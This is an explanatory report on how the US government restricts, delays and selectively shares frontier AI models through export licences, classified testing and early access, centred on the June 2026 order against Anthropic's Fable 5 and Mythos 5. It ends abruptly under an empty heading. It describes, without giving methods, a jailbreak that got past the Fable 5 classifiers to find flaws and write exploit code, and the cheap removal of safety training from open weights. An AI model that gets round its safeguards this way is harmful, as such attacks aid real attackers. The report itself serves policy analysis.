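# Export controls and classification of frontier AI: how governments withhold, delay and selectively share advanced models

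## How states restrict knowledge: licences, secrecy and staged release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Until recently, the company that built such a model decided alone who could use it and when. In 2025 and 2026, governments, above all the US government, began to take part in that decision. They use export licences, classified tests before release, early access for chosen organisations, and requests to keep some research inside small vetted teams. Officials designed most of these measures decades ago for machine tools, missile parts and ciphers, and the measures are often poorly suited to software that people use through a web page.

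On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign nationals on its own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Within hours the company had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

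### Weights, hosted access and open-weight release

A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most companies with frontier models offer hosted access, which means they keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud company's and let customers use the model over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

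Whether a developer hosts its model or releases the weights determines what it can do afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sets out that a company hosting its model can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, shut out an abuser, repair a safeguard for all users at once, or retire the model. Anthropic, for example, kept the data of Fable customers for 30 days so that its staff could study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all these powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain the model, strip out its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer may never hear of it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than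 $200 of computing. Hosting is no guarantee, since other researchers removed the protections of a closed model through the retraining service that its developer sold, but a developer that hosts its model can notice this and close the account.

Toh and Jain argue for keeping the weights of frontier models off the public internet. They acknowledge that open weights let people run models privately on their own machines, audit them independently and reproduce research, and that they reduce dependence on a handful of firms.

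A government can stop the use of a hosted model everywhere with one letter to the company that runs it. To restrict an open-weight model, it has to act before release, because no one can recall the copies afterwards.

Staged release falls between full secrecy and full release. A developer gives a model to successive groups of users over time, often starting with trusted partners, which are organisations allowed to use the model before the public can, or instead of the public.

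### How an export licence works

An export licence is the government permission a seller needs to supply a controlled item to a particular country or person, or for a particular use. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department power to require licences for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Weapons and other military items fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers with its own list. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among some forty states on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member enforces under its own law. It succeeded the committee through which Western states coordinated their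 controls against the Soviet bloc.

An exporter first has to determine whether the EAR apply. Under BIS's *Part 734*, they cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on five facts listed in BIS's *Part 732*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

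An item's classification is its place on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, each divided into the same five groups: equipment, testing and production gear, materials, software, and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read each entry's five-character number. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers, the E stands for technology, and the last three digits fall in the range for national security. BIS created this entry in January 2025 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It announced a few months later that it would not enforce the rule, and it deleted the entry in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

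The exporter next checks the destination against a BIS chart that lists countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X in a cell means that a licence is required. In the bureau's example, an exporter wants to ship a $10,000 item to Chad. The item's entry lists national security, nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism as reasons for control, but the nuclear controls cover only another version of the item. The chart shows an X for Chad under national security and none under anti-terrorism. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000 for this entry, so the item doesn't qualify. The exporter must apply for a licence unless the shipment qualifies for another exception that the entry allows.

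Controls based on the user or the use can cover items that are not on the list. Without a licence, an exporter may not knowingly send any item subject to the EAR to a military intelligence service of China, Russia or certain other countries, and BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. Such controls can also apply after a sale. A November 2026 rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. A data centre that already has the chips needs new permission if it later takes on such a customer.

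Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an Indian engineer on a temporary visa in California reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, the law treats this as an export to India. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that the rule exempts permanent residents (green card holders) and people with protected status, such as refugees. The rule matters a good deal to AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would affect a developer's own foreign staff but not the ordinary customers of a hosted model, who never receive the weights. Whether a customer's remote use of a model is itself an export is disputed.

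The list, the chart and the rules on users are public, but an is-informed letter is a private letter from BIS that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking. BIS's authority to send one comes from a type of clause that recurs in the EAR. In the section on military intelligence, for example, BIS reserves the right to inform a company "individually by specific notice" that certain exports need a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and a public rule has often followed. The letter to Anthropic was of this type but far broader, since it covered every foreign person in the world. The method is fast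 and gives buyers no time to stock up, but other companies cannot see what standard BIS applied or whether it would apply to them too.

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is generally not subject to the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Making it available through a library, an open conference or a public website counts as publication, as does sending a manuscript to a journal with the intention of publishing it. BIS also exempts the results of fundamental research. However, computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun frame remain controlled even when they are on the internet. Encryption has its own rules, under which source code printed in a book is exempt but the same code on a disk remains subject to the EAR.

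If model weights count as technology or software at all, the exclusion takes them out of the EAR's reach once a developer posts them for anyone to copy and share. This is less clear for some open-weight models, which come with conditions on redistribution. A company that keeps its weights private and serves the model behind safeguards remains within the EAR's reach, so the export rules most heavily restrict the developers who already keep the most control over their models.

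### Classification

Classification is the legal marking of information as secret, so that only cleared people may see it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for most American secrets, while the Atomic Energy Act covers secrets about nuclear weapons. Under the order, the president, the vice president, the heads of certain agencies and officials to whom they delegate the power in writing may classify information. They must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The information is marked "confidential", "secret" or "top secret" depending on how serious the expected damage is. It must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control, a condition that is hard to apply when a private laboratory makes the discovery.

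A person needs a clearance to read a classified document. A clearance is the government's finding, usually after a background investigation, that the person can be trusted with secrets up to a given level. The person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means the document's holder is satisfied that the person needs this particular information for a lawful government task. An admiral with a top-secret clearance therefore has no right to read every top-secret file.

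Classification restricts knowledge more tightly than export licensing does. Under the EAR, one American may give controlled technology to another inside the United States without a licence, and both may openly discuss its existence. Classification also keeps information from nearly all Americans, and sometimes even its existence is secret. Export rules bind anyone who holds the controlled item, whereas secrecy rules mainly bind officials, contractors and others who accepted them as a condition of access. To stop a newspaper or a scientist who never accepted those rules from publishing, the government would ordinarily have to seek a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before publication, and American courts apply a heavy presumption against such orders. The export rules exclude published information only if it is unclassified, so a leak does not make a secret free to export.

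### Deny, delay, share, conceal

A state worried about what a model can do has four options, and it can combine them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department denied all foreigners access to two models, shared one of them with selected organisations two weeks later, and gave little explanation.

Denial means keeping a capability from someone, usually a hostile army or intelligence service, for as long as possible. Governments do this by requiring a licence that they intend to refuse or, for a hosted model, by ordering the provider to cut off access. Denial by one country achieves little if the buyer can turn to another supplier, which is why the Western allies coordinated their controls during the Cold War and why the Wassenaar lists exist.

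Delay assumes that the capability will spread anyway, but that the time before it does is useful. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws in their software that a new model would help attackers exploit, and officials can use it to test the model. Staged release is the main tool. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before its release to "other trusted partners", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A licence requirement also causes delay, whatever the outcome, because applications take time.

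Selective sharing is meant to give defenders a capability while attackers still lack it. A government can do this by exempting named recipients from a licence requirement, as Commerce did on 26 June 2026 when it let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Governments can also arrange selective sharing without a legal order. On the same day, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The United States did something similar with GPS until 2000, deliberately degrading the signal that civilians received while its own forces had the accurate one. Woodward and Rogoyski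 (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the possibility of losing the service was enough to make Europe, Russia and China pay for their own systems.

The last option is to keep a capability, or the facts about it, secret. Rivals then don't learn how to do something or, ideally, that it can be done at all, which is often a good part of knowing how. Classification is the main tool. The Patent Office can also issue a secrecy order forbidding an applicant to disclose an invention, and private researchers can be asked to keep their work within a small vetted team. Executive Order 14409 defines a covered frontier model as one that the director of the National Security Agency finds to pass a certain threshold of cyber capability, and the tests behind that threshold are classified. Publishing the tests might well show attackers what to look for, but without them a developer cannot determine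 whether its own model passes. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, Latham & Watkins expects companies with strong cyber models to have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

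## Export controls on models, from the 2025 rule to the June 2026 order

The first American export control on AI models used a published threshold that any developer could check against its own records. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). BIS used the amount of computing as a stand-in for what a model could do.

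### Weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced chips almost without restriction. Most other countries could buy them up to a cap, which would rise if suppliers met security standards or the country's government reached an understanding with the US government. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy them.

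The rule was stricter for weights. Nobody could export controlled weights to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or the allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for the security of networks, buildings, staff and supply chains. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes the licence exception that allowed this, based on where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. A British cloud company could have used the exception to store controlled weights in its own data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company with an equally secure data centre there could not have.

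The rule restricted where copies of a model's weights could go. Mayer Brown points out that it did not control the models themselves, so a customer in Brazil could have kept using an American model hosted in Virginia. Open-weight models were exempt regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. An American developer barred from sending closed weights above the threshold to a laboratory in Beijing could still publish the weights of an equally large model for that laboratory to download.

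### Announced, initiated, rescinded

BIS never enforced the control. Companies had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, 2025). On 13 May, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. Seven Republican senators had asked for its withdrawal in April, arguing that it would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

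An agency repeals a regulation by issuing another one, and Commerce had not done so at that point. Many accounts nevertheless treat the rule as repealed from then or even earlier. Rozenshtein, for instance, writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office, which is wrong about both the date and the legal form. Commerce's own press release was inconsistent, describing the rescission as "announced" on the web page and "initiated" in the PDF.

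The difference between the two words comes from *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed a rulemaking, and that Commerce had not yet taken the necessary steps. GAO also held that the blanket promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to both houses of Congress before it took effect.

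The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, even though the government had promised not to enforce it. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, and in mid-2026 Trump had less than three years left in office, so a later administration could still bring one. Commerce had also drafted a new rule on chip exports, but withdrew it in March 2026 (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*).

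The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the rule "has never been enforced". According to Holland & Knight, BIS also removed a companion provision, which had extended the control to certain weights produced abroad with American technology.

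The Code of Federal Regulations therefore still contained a control on model weights on 12 June 2026, when Commerce acted against Anthropic. The department's letter cited an ECRA power over emerging technologies and the EAR's section on military intelligence instead of that control. It covered use of the running model as well as the weights.

### June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its strongest models to defend software against attack. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive to release publicly with any existing safeguards,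 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The main safeguard Anthropic added to Fable 5 was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so a programmer looking for a security flaw in her own code might well be refused. The company calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin".

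By Friday, officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries a report by Bloomberg News, which saw a copy. Lutnick required Anthropic, until further notice, to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model, re-exporting it or transferring it within a foreign country. The requirement applied to "any destination worldwide" and to every foreign person, wherever that person was. It also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's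 foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not say why the restriction was necessary.

Under this wording, an American in Ohio could still use Fable 5, but Anthropic had to tell that person apart from a Canadian student in the same town. A billing address or an internet connection shows at best where somebody is. Even a passport check might not have been enough, because the phrase "any destination worldwide" seems to cover Americans using the models abroad. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts Anthropic's deadline at roughly 90 minutes, while Anthropic describes the order as taking effect immediately. Either way, the company had no time to build a system for checking its users, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

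According to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals had signed an open letter by Sunday asking the government to lift the order. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and the two sides then negotiated daily. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Members of Congress wrote to Commerce on 18 June to ask what criteria it would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether any other developer had received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

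Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach someone it was not meant for, and had found the safeguards appropriate. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

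Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first, while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. This makes sense if the government cared most about who had the model. Commerce could identify and vet each Mythos 5 user, which is impossible for a product open to the public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and inform it of malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter, report that it allows Commerce to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and gives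 Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

According to Anthropic's announcement, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, American and foreign, although it no longer needed a licence to do so. The government still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 because the company cooperated, and a new licence requirement remained possible.

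### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the most detailed version of the government's case, in a statement quoted by Rozenshtein. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. A senior official likewise blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

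Anthropic said on 12 June that the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. On 30 June it reported test results to support this. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

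These tests are the best public evidence in the dispute. Anthropic ran them itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the report they would need to check the claim. If a small, older model can write the same code, withholding Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything this technique could have given them. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI's view is hard to reconcile with talk of a cyber weapon. However, Anthropic's statement of 12 June left out the exploit code, the part of the Amazon report closest to Sacks's description.

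The government also has an argument that doesn't depend on what the Amazon researchers obtained. Even a modest jailbreak proves that people can get past some of the safeguards, and Anthropic itself rated the model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, but Anthropic had acknowledged that someone would probably find one eventually. An official who takes that seriously may prefer to act before it happens. Anthropic's own publicity strengthened this argument. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who remarked that a company which keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it.

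This reasoning applies to every model whose developer relies on safeguards to contain a dangerous ability, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Some observers suspected retaliation against Anthropic. The jailbreak of Fable 5 also does little to explain why Lutnick's letter covered Mythos 5, since it did not make Mythos 5 any more dangerous in the hands of the vetted partners who already had it.

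The two sides also had no agreed scale for measuring how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addresses only the first of these. A jailbreak could score low on that measure in one demonstration and still be worrying if it worked on many other tasks, though Anthropic denies that this one did.

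### Kessler's testimony

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review of the order and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications along with Commerce, but Commerce can issue an is-informed letter without their formal approval. It could therefore impose a worldwide licence requirement on two models by itself, while an application to let one French bank use one of them would have gone to the other departments as well.

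Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had carried out that evaluation, Kessler said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards, including those in place on 12 June. Both accounts could be true, since an evaluator can rate safeguards highly and still find the remaining risk too great, but Kessler did not tell the committee what CAISI had concluded.

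Members of both parties questioned the bureau's methods. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not mean more national security. The congressional letter of 18 June had cited a section of ECRA as requiring public comment and an interagency process for any general control of this kind. Lutnick had relied on the same section in the order to Anthropic.

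Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary framework of Executive Order 14409. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing now has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

### Since July

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). BIS's November rule restricts chips and remote access to computing power but adds no control on models to replace 4E091. No licence requirement for a later model is publicly known, but one could exist, because BIS sends is-informed letters privately and the public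 learned of the June order when Anthropic announced it.

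## Secret thresholds, early government access and paused research

Ten days before the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which takes a gentler approach to the same kind of model. Since then, officials have persuaded OpenAI to delay a model and have kept the scheme's rules secret. According to press reports, they also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their research. The order is public and the companies have confirmed part of the rest, but several of the most striking claims come only from journalists' unnamed sources.

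### What the order provides

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In Section 2, on defence, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws, check them and decide which to patch first. He also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

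Section 3 required the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA) to set up a process for testing the models and a voluntary framework for developers by 1 August. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's classified networks. The NSA's director decides which models are covered frontier models, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA.

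The classified benchmark behind that decision measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes covered models as the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which is broader than the order's text. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn how its model did but has no right to that information.

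Suppose a developer plans to give a model called Heron to its first outside users on 1 May. In February, while still training the model, the company asks the government whether Heron qualifies as a covered frontier model, and evaluators run the classified tests. If Heron falls below the threshold, the framework no longer applies and the company can release the model as it likes. Otherwise, the NSA director designates Heron a covered frontier model.

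The company may then let the government use Heron from 1 April, 30 days before its trusted partners get it. That is the longest head start the order provides for. The two sides first agree on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and what officials may use the model for. They also choose the partners together, perhaps a regional power company, a bank and the maker of a widely used operating system. On 1 May these partners get Heron and start looking for flaws in their own systems.

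The order sets no date for public release and no minimum length for the partners' head start. Officials who object to what they find in April can warn the company, but Section 3 gives them no power to stop Heron's release in May. The company could also have skipped the process without penalty under the order.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but they can still use other laws. Section 5 preserves departments' existing powers and rules out any right that a company could enforce in court. Commerce relied on export law for its order of 12 June against Anthropic, so the order did not contradict the text of the disclaimer, although the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. Still, developers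 who took the disclaimer as a promise that the government would not require permission could rely on it for only ten days.

The Congressional Research Service sees gaps in the scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Those that take part may face searching questions about how they built and trained their models. Their answers are then stored in federal computer systems, which gives hackers a reason to attack those systems. Trump also provided no new money for the work.

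Three days after the order, he issued a related memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. So the NSA may well want to use the unreleased models it tests for danger.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

OpenAI went through a similar process before the framework existed. On 26 June, the day Commerce restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but instead began with a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the chief executive, introduced the change with the words "Bad news". OpenAI wrote in its announcement, which the Center for American Progress quotes, that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand and was limiting the launch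 at their request.

The government's request is therefore documented, at least by OpenAI. There is less evidence about how the delay ended. On 8 July, twelve days after the launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Altman's post gives a reason for the request or a test that the model had to pass. The threshold for covered frontier models was not due until August, so GPT-5.6 may not have had that status during the delay.

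Practice also differed from the text of the order, which lets the government help choose the early partners but gives it no say over the date of public release. OpenAI's wording suggests that, for GPT-5.6, the company chose the partners and informed the government, but needed the government's approval for public release.

The delay was formally voluntary, since OpenAI agreed to it. The Center for American Progress argues that such a request carries an implicit threat when Commerce has just forced a competitor's models offline. It infers this from the timing and has no statement from OpenAI to support it. The inference is fair, because Altman made it plain that OpenAI would have preferred to launch right away, and BIS could have immediately used the same power against OpenAI that it had used against Anthropic.

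### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, is a critic of the scheme, but supporters would need these basic facts too. The technology news site The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

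The order requires only part of this secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process, and there are good reasons for that. Details of the tests could give attackers clues, and a developer who knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the order does not call for secrecy about the procedure, such as how a developer applies, how long the review takes, who signs the decision and whether the developer can contest it. A start-up whose next model may come near the threshold needs those facts to plan a launch, and they would be of little use to attackers.

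Government testing of AI models was also fairly opaque before the order. Under earlier agreements, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, received major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

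*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article of 6 December, cites anonymous sources in reporting that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. According to the article, the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and its reasons for hiding this are not entirely clear. The article does not identify the models or give dates.

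The "several" models in VandeHei's report could be Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose troubles were already public, or models unknown outside the companies and the government. The second possibility would be much bigger news, and would raise the question of how officials rejected the models, since Section 3 gives them no power to do so. The developers may have agreed to a request, or Commerce may have sent a private is-informed letter. Until someone names one of the models, the safest conclusion from the report is that the review is stricter in practice than on paper, as the delay of GPT-5.6 had already suggested.

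### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

The government's most unusual request concerned research. Websites, banks and messaging services rely on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. The two most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Gongora's *Digital security* gives the standard example: a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but would take an impractical amount of time to work out which two primes produced the answer.

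In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve such problems quickly. Nobody has yet built one that powerful, but NIST has issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. American and British authorities had set the start of 2031 as the target for switching to it. They assumed the danger would come from quantum computers, but a shortcut that worked on ordinary computers could arrive much sooner.

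On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

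According to VandeHei's unnamed sources, private talks had been going on since the summer and involved at least three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The sources say the companies told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies' own statement is more cautious. It contains no estimate of how close they are to a working attack, and Google did not sign it.

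#### The request to pause

On 3 December, the *New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) is the fullest summary. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report by the next day. VandeHei independently reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

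Accounts differ on whether the NSA asked the companies to stop the research. According to Faisal's summary, the agency wanted them to stop, and to confine whatever they did afterwards. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which condenses a report by the German technology outlet Heise, describes a request to carry on such research only through tightly defined teams. A company that ran a new experiment soon after the request would have been ignoring the NSA by Faisal's account, but might have been complying by Head Topics'.

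The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) concluded that the companies "appeared to confirm" that they were still running encryption tests, and quoted their line that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That line is weak support for the conclusion, because the companies were paraphrasing a cryptographer, Shafi Goldwasser. Their present-tense sentence saying that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release is better evidence. But a company could keep testing what new models can do while pausing work on turning a known weakness into a working attack.

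The companies say they have limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those used only internally, do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures fit with a confined team, though the companies do not mention one.

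#### Two warnings on one day

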